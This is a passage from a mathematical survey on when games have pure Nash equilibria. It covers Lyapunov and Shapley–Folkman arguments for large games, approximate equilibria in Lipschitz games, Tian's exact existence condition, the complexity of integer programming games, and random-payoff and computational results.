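Suppose there are two strategies, 0 and 1. Let $M$ be the set of players who mix, and let $g(t)$ be the probability that player $t$ chooses 1. For each $c$ between 0 and 1, let $A_c$ be the set of players in $M$ with $g(t) \ge c$. Then

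$$\int_0^1 \mu_j(A_c)\,dc = \int_M g\,d\mu_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

The left-hand side is an average of totals that pure choices produce, and the right-hand side is the total that the mixtures produce. By Lyapunov's theorem, such an average is also the total produced when the players in some set $A$ choose 1 and the rest of $M$ choose 0. If the players in $M$ switch to these choices, the totals don't change. Those players were indifferent between 0 and 1, so everyone is still playing a best response. With more than two strategies, the same method works on each group of players who mix the same strategies.

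If only one share matters, picking a set of the right size is enough. Lyapunov's theorem makes it possible to preserve several averages at once, such as separate shares for young and old players. Schmeidler's result therefore extends to payoffs that depend on the shares within finitely many groups.

The existence result also extends beyond finite strategy sets. Rath (1992), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, proves it for any compact strategy set in Euclidean space, convex or not, when each player's payoff depends on the others only through their average strategy.

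### Too many averages

The restriction to finitely many averages matters even with two strategies. In an example from *Large Games with a Bio-Social Typology*, by Khan, Rath and colleagues, players' ages are spread evenly over $[0,1]$. Each player wants to choose whichever of Heads or Tails is less common among younger players.

Suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which, at some age, more of the younger players have chosen Heads than Tails. Everyone between that age and the last earlier age at which the two were equal saw a majority for Heads and chose Tails. Tails would then have the majority at the later age, which is a contradiction. A majority for Tails is impossible for the same reason. The players who choose Heads must therefore make up exactly half of every age interval. No measurable set does this, because around almost every point a measurable set fills either nearly all or nearly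 none of a small enough interval. The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which everyone tosses a fair coin.

With finitely many players of different ages, the same game has an exact pure equilibrium in which the youngest chooses Heads, the next youngest Tails, and so on. As the number of players grows, the choices alternate more rapidly with age and do not converge to any assignment of choices to the points of $[0,1]$. In the game of conformists and contrarians, by contrast, only the continuum version has an exact equilibrium.

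When players have infinitely many strategies, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even if payoffs depend only on the distribution of choices. Suppose players choose from $[-1,1]$, and player $t$'s best choice is always $t$ or $-t$. Each choice then identifies the player, so payoffs can reward balance between $t$ and $-t$ at every $t$. With such payoffs, a pure equilibrium always exists when the common strategy set is finite, or countably infinite and compact, but it can fail to exist when the set is uncountable. Khan, Rath and Sun (1994) settled this question, which had been open since Schmeidler's paper, with counterexamples in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games with a Continuum of Players*.

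Andreu Mas-Colell avoided the problem in *On a theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) by redefining equilibrium. He described a game by the distribution of payoff functions in the population, and an equilibrium as a joint distribution of payoff functions and strategies. The joint distribution shows how many players of each kind choose each strategy, but not which players they are. With continuous payoffs, such an equilibrium exists for any compact strategy set with a notion of distance. In the age game, half the players of every age could choose Heads. However, there may be no way to assign a strategy to each point of $[0,1]$ that produces the equilibrium distribution.

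Another remedy is a richer set of players. Suppose the players in the age game are the points of a square, with age as the horizontal coordinate. Those in the upper half can then choose Heads and those in the lower half Tails, because the vertical coordinate has no effect on payoffs. In *Why Saturated Probability Spaces Are Necessary*, Keisler and Sun (2009) show that a set of players guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game of this kind, including those with uncountably many strategies, if and only if the set is saturated. This means that for every part of the set with positive measure, no countable list of sets generates all the measurable subsets of that part, even if we ignore sets of measure zero. A product of uncountably many copies of $[0,1]$ is saturated, but the interval and the square are not.

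Lloyd Shapley objected that the measurability requirement rules out some combinations of choices, even though players are supposed to choose independently and each choice is open to the player making it. In *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler (2020) respond by treating every set of players as measurable, and prove that an approximate form of equilibrium exists. Shapley's objection has some force in the age game, where no individual player's options explain why an even split at every age is impossible.

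### The Shapley–Folkman theorem

When there are finitely many players, a theorem of Shapley and Jon Folkman takes the place of Lyapunov's. Ross Starr published it in 1969, in a study of markets where consumers' preferences are not convex. The sum of several sets is the set of all points we can get by adding one point from each.

> *Shapley–Folkman theorem.* Let $S_1, \dots, S_n$ be non-empty sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Every point in the convex hull of their sum can be written as $x_1 + \dots + x_n$, where each $x_i$ is in the convex hull of $S_i$, and $x_i$ is in $S_i$ itself for all but at most $d$ indices $i$.

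To prove it, we write the point as a sum of weighted averages, $\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_{ij} s_{ij}$, with each $s_{ij}$ in $S_i$ and $\sum_j \lambda_{ij} = 1$ for each $i$. The weights then satisfy $d + n$ linear equations, one for each of the $d$ coordinates and one for each of the $n$ sets. By a version of Carathéodory's theorem, some non-negative solution has at most $d + n$ positive weights. Each set has at least one positive weight, so at most $d$ sets can have more than one.

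If every set has diameter at most $\Delta$, replacing the $d$ exceptional points with allowed ones moves the sum by at most $d\Delta$, however large $n$ is. The average therefore moves by at most $d\Delta/n$.

Liu, Oudjane and Wan (2020), in *Approximate Nash equilibria in large non-convex aggregative games*, combine this idea with the convexified game of the previous section. Suppose each player's payoff depends on their own strategy and on the average of everyone's strategies, a list of $q$ numbers. The strategy sets are compact, with diameter at most $\Delta$, and may have any shape. The payoff must be upper semicontinuous, but it may jump as the player's own strategy changes, as it does with a set-up cost. If the average moves by a distance $h$, the payoff from any given strategy changes by at most $Hh$.

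1. The convexified game has an equilibrium. Each player's strategy there is an average of allowed strategies that are all best responses.
2. Choose one of these allowed strategies for each player so that the population average stays as close as possible to its old value. By the Shapley–Folkman theorem, it need not move far.
3. Payoffs therefore change only slightly, and the chosen strategies are still nearly best responses.

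The result is a pure epsilon-equilibrium with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2H(\sqrt q + 1)\Delta}{n}.$$

Liu and colleagues were motivated by electric-vehicle charging, where drivers face non-convex limits on how they can charge. With 1,000 vehicles and payoffs that depend on average use in each of 24 hours, $\varepsilon$ is about $0.012H\Delta$. Choosing the best combination in step 2 is generally hard. As an alternative, Liu and colleagues let each driver draw independently from the strategies in their own average, which gives an approximate mixed equilibrium.

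### Players with little influence

Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, measure influence by $\delta$, the largest change in any player's payoff when one other player switches strategy. This can be small even when payoffs do not depend on averages. For example, players in a network may care only about their neighbours, and only a little about each one.

> *Theorem of Azrieli and Shmaya.* A game with $n$ players and at most $m$ strategies each has a pure epsilon-equilibrium if
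> $$\delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{8n \ln(2mn)}}.$$

The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem, and draws one pure strategy for each player from it. The payoff of any given strategy against the other players' drawn strategies depends on many independent choices, each with an effect of at most $\delta$, so it is probably close to its expected value. With the stated bound on $\delta$, the probability that it differs from that value by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is less than $1/(mn)$. There are at most $mn$ pairs of a player and a strategy, so with positive probability no payoff differs by more than $\varepsilon/2$. In such a draw, the payoff of a player's own strategy is at most $\varepsilon/2$ below its expected value and that of any alternative is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above, so no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching.

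The table gives the largest influence allowed when each player has two strategies. The last column is for anonymous games, in which all players have the same strategies and care only about how many others choose each one.

| Players | Simple bound, $\varepsilon/(2n)$ | Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem | Anonymous games, $\varepsilon/(2m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $\varepsilon/200$ | $\varepsilon/69$ | $\varepsilon/4$ |
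| 10,000 | $\varepsilon/20{,}000$ | $\varepsilon/921$ | $\varepsilon/4$ |

The simple bound covers games in which all the other players together can barely affect a player's payoff, so everyone can choose a best response to an arbitrary profile. With 10,000 players, the theorem's bound allows the others' combined influence on a player's payoff to be almost $11\varepsilon$.

The bound for anonymous games does not depend on $n$. Azrieli and Shmaya prove it by using the Shapley–Folkman theorem to turn a mixed equilibrium into a pure profile in which nearly as many players choose each strategy as in the mixed equilibrium. In the game of conformists and contrarians, $\delta = 1/(n-1)$, so the bound guarantees a pure epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 4/(n-1)$, which is four times the $\varepsilon$ of the profile found earlier.

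Drawing actions at random from a mixed equilibrium would not be enough to prove the anonymous bound. Azrieli and Shmaya describe a town with one restaurant. Going there has a payoff of 1 if attendance is within a narrow band around half the town, and gradually less outside it, while staying at home always has a payoff of about 1/2. Everyone tossing a coin is an equilibrium. But in a large enough town, the resulting attendance is usually either inside the band, where people at home would gain by going, or so far outside it that people at the restaurant would gain by leaving. An approximate pure equilibrium still exists, at an attendance where going also has a payoff of about 1/2, but the coin tosses rarely produce it.

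For general games, the theorem is close to the best possible. For every large enough even $n$, Azrieli and Shmaya construct an $n$-player game with two strategies per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and influence at most $60/\sqrt n$ that has no pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 1/3$. The players form two equal groups, and each player chooses one side of a coin to play in Matching Pennies against everyone in the other group. In each pair, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, and these roles are assigned so that, whatever the players choose, someone can gain more than $1/3$ by switching sides.

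The number of strategies also has to stay moderate. If each player can choose heads or tails separately for every opponent, each has $2^{n/2}$ strategies, and a pure $\varepsilon$-equilibrium can fail to exist for $\varepsilon = 1/8$ even with influence as low as $1/n$.

### Approximate and exact equilibria

Some epsilon-equilibria are poor predictions. In an example from Carmona and Podczeck, each of $n$ players chooses a number from 0 to 1, and everyone's payoff is the average of all the numbers. If everyone chooses 0, no player can gain more than $1/n$ by deviating, so with 10,000 players this is an epsilon-equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Yet choosing 1 is strictly better for each player whatever the others do, and if everyone chose 1, each player would get 1 instead of 0.

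A large population does not guarantee an exact pure equilibrium. Suppose 9,998 players each prefer 1 to 0 whatever anyone else does, and two more play Matching Pennies with each other. The game then has no pure equilibrium, because one of the two always gains by switching. If the loser pays the winner $\eta$, that gain is $2\eta$, however many other players there are. A pure profile can therefore be a good approximation only if $\eta$ is small. Schmeidler's theorem allows such a pair in a continuum of players, but its equilibrium condition does not apply to them because two players have measure zero.

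Exact equilibria are nevertheless typical in some large games. Carmona and Podczeck study games in which payoffs are smooth and depend on finitely many averages of the others' strategies. Strategy sets need not be convex, but they must consist of solid regions and their boundaries, and best responses must lie in the interior. For each distribution of payoff functions in an open and dense set, Carmona and Podczeck prove that every large enough finite game close to that distribution has a pure equilibrium in which each player's best response is unique. These assumptions exclude integer strategies, but their 2020 companion paper gives analogous results for finite strategy sets.

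Small differences in taste can produce an exact equilibrium. Suppose $n$ is a multiple of 4, and half the conformists and half the contrarians get a small bonus for choosing 1, while the rest get the same bonus for choosing 0. If each player chooses the strategy that earns them the bonus, exactly half the population chooses 1. A conformist would gain $1/(n-1)$ by switching but lose the bonus, so any bonus above $1/(n-1)$ makes this an exact pure equilibrium. With 100 players, a bonus of 0.011 is enough.

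## Exact conditions for existence and the difficulty of checking them

Most of the conditions in the earlier sections are sufficient for a pure equilibrium but not necessary, so a game that fails them all may still have one. Tian (2015), in *On the existence of equilibria in games with arbitrary strategy spaces*, replaces continuity and quasi-concavity with a single condition that is necessary for a pure equilibrium, and also sufficient if the set of strategy profiles is compact. The condition applies to convex and non-convex strategy sets, including sets of integers, but it helps little in deciding whether a particular integer game has an equilibrium.

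### Tian's condition

Let $\Psi(x,y)$ be the Nikaido–Isoda function from the section on convex hulls, which sums each player's gain from switching alone from $x_i$ to $y_i$. The condition, recursive diagonal transfer continuity, takes three steps to define.

1. Profile $y$ *upsets* profile $x$ if $\Psi(x,y) > 0$. No profile upsets itself, and a profile is a pure equilibrium exactly when nothing upsets it. If one player can gain by deviating, the profile with only that player's strategy changed upsets $x$. Conversely, if the gains have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive.
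2. Profile $y$ *recursively upsets* $x$ if a finite chain of profiles leads from $x$ to $y$ and each profile in the chain upsets the one before it.
3. The game is *recursively diagonally transfer continuous* if, for every profile $x$ that is not an equilibrium, there are a starting profile $z^0$ and a neighbourhood $V$ of $x$ such that every profile that recursively upsets $z^0$ also upsets every profile in $V$.

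> *Tian's theorem.* If the set of strategy profiles is compact, the game has a pure equilibrium if and only if it is recursively diagonally transfer continuous.

Tian (2014), in *A Full Characterization on Fixed-Point Theorem, Minimax Inequality, Saddle Point*, proves a more general version without any fixed-point theorem. The condition is trivially necessary. If the game has an equilibrium, that equilibrium can serve as $z^0$ for every $x$. Nothing upsets it, so no chain starts there and the condition holds.

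For the other direction, suppose the condition holds but there is no equilibrium. By compactness, finitely many of the neighbourhoods, $V_1, \dots, V_T$, cover all the profiles. Since there is no equilibrium, for each $i$ some profile $z^i$ upsets the starting profile for $V_i$, and therefore every profile in $V_i$.

- $z^1$ is outside $V_1$, because it would otherwise upset itself. Number the neighbourhoods so that it lies in $V_2$.
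- $z^2$ then upsets $z^1$, so a chain leads to $z^2$ from the first starting profile as well as from the second. Hence $z^2$ upsets everything in $V_1$ and $V_2$ and lies outside both.
- Continuing in this way, $z^T$ lies outside all the neighbourhoods, which is impossible because they cover every profile.

In a finite game, $V$ can consist of $x$ alone. The game from Nash's 1951 paper in the first section has the equilibria $(a,\alpha)$ and $(b,\beta)$. It satisfies the condition because for each of the other two profiles we can choose $z^0 = (a,\alpha)$, which no profile upsets.

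In Matching Pennies, as written in Example A, $(1,0)$ upsets $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ upsets $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ upsets $(1,1)$, and $(0,0)$ upsets $(0,1)$. If both players switch at once, one gain of 2 and one loss of 2 cancel, so there are no other upsets. From any starting profile, the chains reach all four profiles. The condition therefore holds at a profile $x$ only if all four profiles upset $x$, but $x$ does not upset itself, so the condition fails at every profile.

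The "if" direction can fail without compactness. In an example of Tian's, a single player wants the largest possible number strictly between 0 and 1. For any $x$, every chain that starts slightly above $x$ leads to still larger numbers, which beat everything close to $x$. The condition therefore holds, but there is no best choice. For sets that are not compact, Tian gives a version of the condition that uses a compact subset $D$ of the profiles. Chains must stay inside $D$, and if a profile outside $D$ upsets the starting profile, some profile inside $D$ must also upset it.

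### Earlier transfer conditions

In *Characterizations of the Existence of Equilibria in Games*, Baye, Tian and Zhou (1993) replaced continuity with one condition and quasi-concavity with another.

- *Diagonal transfer continuity.* For every profile $x$ that is not an equilibrium, some single profile upsets everything in a neighbourhood of $x$.
- *Diagonal transfer quasi-concavity.* For any finite list of deviations $y^1, \dots, y^m$, there are profiles $x^1, \dots, x^m$ with the following property: for any selection of the $x^k$, and any point $x$ in the convex hull of the selection, at least one of the corresponding $y^k$ does not upset $x$.

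Every game with a pure equilibrium satisfies the second condition, since we can set every $x^k$ equal to that equilibrium. If the strategy sets are compact and convex, the two conditions together guarantee a pure equilibrium.

Neither condition helps with integer strategy sets. The first holds in every finite game, because a neighbourhood can be a single profile. The second refers to points in a convex hull, where an integer game has no payoffs. If we consider only the allowed points of the hull, Matching Pennies satisfies both conditions, since we can take $x^k = y^k$ and no profile upsets itself. Tian's recursive condition avoids this problem because it follows chains of deviations instead of using convex hulls.

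Nessah and Tian (2012), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, weaken the continuity requirement. Their condition is that for every non-equilibrium $x$ there is a profile $y$ such that, at each profile near $x$, some player would gain by switching to their part of $y$. The player who gains may differ between nearby profiles. Both diagonal transfer continuity and better-reply security imply this condition. A counterexample by Reny shows that it does not guarantee an equilibrium, even when strategy sets are compact and convex and payoffs are bounded and quasi-concave. Under those assumptions, an equilibrium does exist if, for each non-equilibrium $x$, the same player gains at every nearby profile by switching to the same strategy.

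### Does the exact condition add anything?

For a finite game, Tian's condition arguably comes close to restating that an equilibrium exists. Tian proves necessity by using the equilibrium as the starting profile, and calls the result trivial. In the version for non-compact sets, the proof lets $D$ contain only the equilibrium.

Checking the condition takes far more steps than marking the best responses in the payoff table, as does Sato and Ito's test for partially monotone games.

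Tian presents the theorem as unifying because one condition replaces various combinations of continuity and quasi-concavity, and because it covers preferences that payoff functions cannot represent. The more general version also characterises fixed points and saddle points. Any hypothesis that guarantees a pure equilibrium on a compact set must imply Tian's condition, just as it must imply every other exact condition, including the statement that an equilibrium exists. To derive the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem from Tian's, we would still have to show that continuous, quasi-concave payoffs satisfy the recursive condition, and the obvious way to do so is to prove that an equilibrium exists.

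The theorem is a useful description of games without an equilibrium, but it does not provide a test for whether a given game has one. In a game without an equilibrium, deviations from every starting profile lead to further deviations without end, and on a compact set they cannot all lead away from the same region.

### Why a quick test is unlikely

A finite game is easy to check if its payoffs are listed in a table. An integer programming game is instead specified by a list of constraints and a payoff formula, a short description that can represent an enormous table. A player with 50 yes-or-no decisions can have up to $2^{50}$ strategies, about $10^{15}$.

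Carvalho and colleagues prove in their 2017 paper that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the questions of the form "is there an $x$ such that, for every $y$, a given statement about $x$ and $y$ is true?", where $x$ and $y$ have short descriptions and the statement is quick to check. For pure equilibria, $x$ is a strategy profile, $y$ is a deviation by one player, and the statement is that the deviation does not help that player.

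The better-known class NP contains questions with only the first part, "is there an $x$ such that...?", for which a proposed answer is quick to check. Checking a proposed equilibrium may not be quick, because there can be too many deviations to try.

"Complete" means that every question in the class can be translated quickly into this one. An exact condition for existence that was always quick to check would therefore imply P = NP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Even if the condition only guaranteed short evidence that was quick to verify but hard to find, NP would equal its complementary class coNP, which most of them also doubt.

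Carvalho and colleagues prove completeness by reduction from a knapsack problem with two decision-makers, which earlier work had shown to be $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. There are $n$ items, and item $i$ has weight $b_i$. A blocker can first remove items, and removing item $i$ uses $a_i$ of a total allowance $A$. A packer then tries to fill a knapsack to exactly its limit $B$ with the remaining items. The problem is to decide whether the blocker can prevent this.

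The proof turns this into a game between two players who make only yes-or-no decisions. (Assume that the weights are positive and $B$ is at least 2.) Player 1 chooses which items to block, $x_i$, and which to shadow, $p_i$, and whether to raise a flag, $f$. The constraints are

$$\sum_i a_i x_i \le A, \qquad x_i + p_i \le 1, \qquad f + p_i \le 1.$$

Player 2 chooses which items to pack, $y_i$, and whether to take a safe option, $q$, subject to $\sum_i b_i y_i + Bq \le B$. The safe option therefore leaves no room for any items. The payoffs are

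$$u_1 = (B-1)fq + \sum_i b_i p_i y_i, \qquad u_2 = (B-1)q + \sum_i b_i y_i(1 - x_i - p_i).$$

Player 2 gets $B-1$ from the safe option and $B$ from a full knapsack of items that player 1 has neither blocked nor shadowed.

1. Suppose a successful blocking plan exists. Let player 1 use it and raise the flag, and let player 2 take the safe option. Player 1 gets $B-1$, the most available when player 2 packs nothing. Player 2 also gets $B-1$ and cannot get more by packing, since the usable items never add up to $B$. This is a pure equilibrium.
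2. Conversely, suppose there is a pure equilibrium in which player 2 takes the safe option. Player 1 must then raise the flag to get a positive payoff, and so shadows nothing. Player 2 has no better packing, so the items that player 1 blocks form a successful plan.
3. There is no equilibrium in which player 2 declines the safe option. Player 1's best response would be to shadow every packed item. Player 2 would then get 0 and would do better with the safe option.

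The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the blocker can succeed. For example, suppose there are two items with weights 2 and 3, the weight limit is 5, and each item costs 1 to block. With a budget of 1, player 1 can block the first item. Player 2 then gets at most 3 from packing and prefers the safe option, which has a payoff of 4. With a budget of 0, there is no pure equilibrium. If player 2 takes the safe option, player 1 raises the flag, and player 2 then packs both items for a payoff of 5. Player 1 then shadows those items, so player 2 returns to the safe option.

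Checking for a pure equilibrium is thus hard even with two players, yes-or-no decisions and payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy. But completeness is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out quick tests for special classes, such as the potential games and symmetric games of earlier sections, or methods that usually work in practice.

### Mixed equilibria when strategy sets are unbounded

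A mixed equilibrium always exists if the strategy sets are non-empty and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. In 2017, Carvalho and colleagues claimed that deciding whether one exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete when strategy sets may be unbounded. In their proof, they assumed without justification that one of the players could not guarantee a payoff of 1 whenever the answer to the original problem was no.

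Carvalho (2019), in *A Note on the Complexity of Integer Programming Games*, credits Sriram Sankaranarayanan with noticing the gap in the earlier proof and gives a new one. The result for pure equilibria is unaffected. The new proof starts from a different problem: deciding whether a given range of consecutive integers contains a number $S$ that is not the sum of any subset of given positive integers $q_1, \dots, q_k$.

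In the corresponding game, player 2 chooses a number $w$ from the range and a second number $w_0$ with no upper limit. Player 1 chooses an integer $z$ from the range and makes yes-or-no decisions $z_0, \dots, z_k$, subject to $\tfrac12 z_0 + \sum_i q_i z_i \le z$. With $Q = \sum_i q_i$, the payoffs are

$$u_1 = \tfrac12 z_0 + \sum_i q_i z_i + Qz(2w - z), \qquad u_2 = (1 - z_0)w_0.$$

The last term of $u_1$ makes player 1 want to match $w$, and the other terms make player 1 want to fill as much of $z$ as possible.

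- If some $S$ in the range is not a subset sum, let player 2 choose $w = S$ and $w_0 = 0$. Player 1 chooses $z = S$. The selected $q_i$ then add up to at most $S - 1$, which leaves room for the extra half, so $z_0 = 1$. Player 2 gets 0 whatever $w_0$ is, and the game has an equilibrium.
- If every number in the range is a subset sum, player 1 can fill any $z$ exactly and always sets $z_0 = 0$. Player 2 then wants $w_0$ to be as large as possible, so there is no equilibrium. Mixing does not help, since player 1 sets $z_0 = 0$ against every mixture.

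This shows that the mixed-equilibrium problem is at least as hard as any in $\Sigma_2^p$. The 2017 paper's only argument that the problem also belongs to $\Sigma_2^p$ is an analogy with the pure case. The analogy works if an equilibrium, where one exists, has a short description.

### Games with random payoffs

If every payoff in a game is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that nothing favours a pure equilibrium, the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, whatever the size of the game. Ties have probability zero, so in a given profile a player with $m$ strategies is playing a best response with probability $1/m$, independently of the other players. Multiplying these probabilities across players shows that each of the $N$ profiles is a pure equilibrium with probability $1/N$, so the expected number is $N \cdot 1/N = 1$.

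The number varies from game to game, so some games have several equilibria and others have none. With two players and $m$ strategies each, two equilibria cannot be in the same row or column. There are $\binom{m}{k}^2 k!$ ways to place $k$ equilibria, and each placement has probability $1/m^{2k}$. By inclusion–exclusion, the probability of at least one pure equilibrium is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{m}{k}^2 \frac{k!}{m^{2k}}.$$

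As $m$ grows, the $k$-th term approaches $(-1)^{k+1}/k!$, and the sum approaches $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Goldberg, Goldman and Newman found this limit in 1968, and Melvin Dresher extended it to more players in 1970. The limit holds only if at least two players' strategy sets grow. In a two-player game where one player always has two strategies, the limit is 75%.

The limit changes if the players' payoffs in the same profile are correlated. Yosef Rinott and Marco Scarsini showed in 2000, for normally distributed payoffs that are independent between profiles, that the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to 1 under positive correlation and to 0 under negative correlation. At one extreme, if two players always receive the same payoff, the profile with the highest payoff is an equilibrium. At the other, if a two-player game is zero-sum, the probability of a pure equilibrium is $(m!)^2/(2m-1)!$.

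| Strategies per player | Zero-sum | Independent payoffs | Identical payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 30.0% | 78.6% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 67.2% | 100% |
| limit | 0% | 63.2% | 100% |

These figures don't reliably predict what happens in games that come from applications. When a formula determines the payoffs, neighbouring profiles usually have similar payoffs, whereas in the games behind these figures they are unrelated. For example, Cournot competition with linear demand and whole-number outputs always has a pure equilibrium.

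### Searching for equilibria in practice

In *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints* (October 2026), Hao, Lee and colleagues tested how often this worst-case difficulty appears. Their method finds a pure equilibrium or proves that there is none. It extends the ZERO Regrets algorithm of Dragotto and Scatamacchia to games with finitely many integer profiles and shared constraints. Players in these games minimise costs, which this report restates as payoffs.

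1. Ignore the equilibrium requirement and use an integer-programming solver to look for the feasible profile with the highest total payoff.
2. Compute each player's best response to any profile the solver proposes. If nobody can gain, the profile is an equilibrium, and the solver keeps it unless it finds a better one.
3. If player $i$ would gain by switching to $t$, add the inequality
$$u_i(x) \ge u_i(t, x_{-i}) - M\,\delta_i(t, x_{-i})$$
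and continue the search. Here $\delta_i$ is 0 if the rivals' choices leave $t$ feasible and at least 1 if they do not, and $M$ is a large constant.

Every equilibrium satisfies these inequalities, and each inequality rules out the profile that led to it. If there are finitely many profiles, the search must end. If no profile satisfies all the inequalities, the game has no pure equilibrium. The term with $M$ is needed because a deviation may be possible against some rival choices and not others. For instance, if $x_1 + x_2 \le 6$, player 1 can switch to 4 only when $x_2$ is at most 2.

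The 3,300 test games comprised 1,684 bin-packing games, 128 network games and 1,488 knapsack games. In the main experiment, with a limit of ten minutes per game, the method found a pure equilibrium in 3,257 games and certified that 16 had none, of which 15 were bin-packing games and one was a knapsack game. A further search found equilibria in five more games, which left 22 undecided. According to the paper's abstract, the method found a socially optimal equilibrium in all but 43 games, but the solver proved optimality in only 3,206.

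The high success rate partly reflects the choice of games. In 1,416 of the knapsack games, a pure equilibrium must exist because each player's payoff depends only on their own selection, as in Sagratella's example of firms that share limited resources. In the other 72, players can help or hurt each other by choosing the same items. Of the 24 games in the most adversarial group, 12 have a known equilibrium, one has none, and 11 are undecided.

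The certificates of non-existence depend on the solver's numerical tolerances, and Hao and colleagues did not recheck them in exact arithmetic. Earlier work had proved by hand that one of the games has no equilibrium. In that game, five players each divide five units among four bins that hold eight units each. In the bin-packing games where the main experiment found no equilibrium, the method found profiles in which no player's cost was more than about 8% above the lowest they could achieve by deviating.

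Hao and colleagues also prove a result about where equilibria can lie when costs are concave, so that payoffs are convex in each player's own strategy. They assume that, for any feasible choices by the rivals, a player's options are the integer points of a polytope whose corners are all integer points.

By the vertex theorem, in any pure equilibrium of such a game, each player's payoff is constant on the smallest face of the polytope that contains their strategy. If a player's payoff is strictly convex in their own strategy, their equilibrium strategy is a vertex.

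The corners are allowed deviations, so none gives a higher payoff than the equilibrium strategy $x_i$. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so no fractional point gives a higher payoff either. Now take any other point $y$ on the smallest face that contains $x_i$. Since $x_i$ is not on the boundary of this face, it lies strictly between $y$ and another point $z$ of the face. By convexity, the payoff at $x_i$ is at most a weighted average of the payoffs at $y$ and $z$. Neither payoff exceeds the one at $x_i$, so both equal it.

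In the bin-packing games, each bin has a fixed cost, which its users share in proportion to the space they take. Suppose a player has four units to place, and there are two bins that each cost 1, already hold three units of other players' goods, and have room for four more. Putting two units in each bin costs the player $2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8$, while putting all four in one bin costs $4/7$, or about 0.57. A player who is alone in a bin pays its whole cost however much they put in it, so costs are not strictly concave and an equilibrium strategy need not be a corner. But Hao and colleagues show that if all bins have the same capacity, any pure equilibrium can be rearranged, without changing anyone's cost, into one where each player uses at most one partly filled bin.

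The theorem reduces the number of profiles to search, but it does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. On the 842 bin-packing games with identical bins and equal-sized items, adding the one-partly-filled-bin rule cut the average solution time from 13.0 to 8.4 seconds and reduced the number of games that reached the time limit from 16 to 9.
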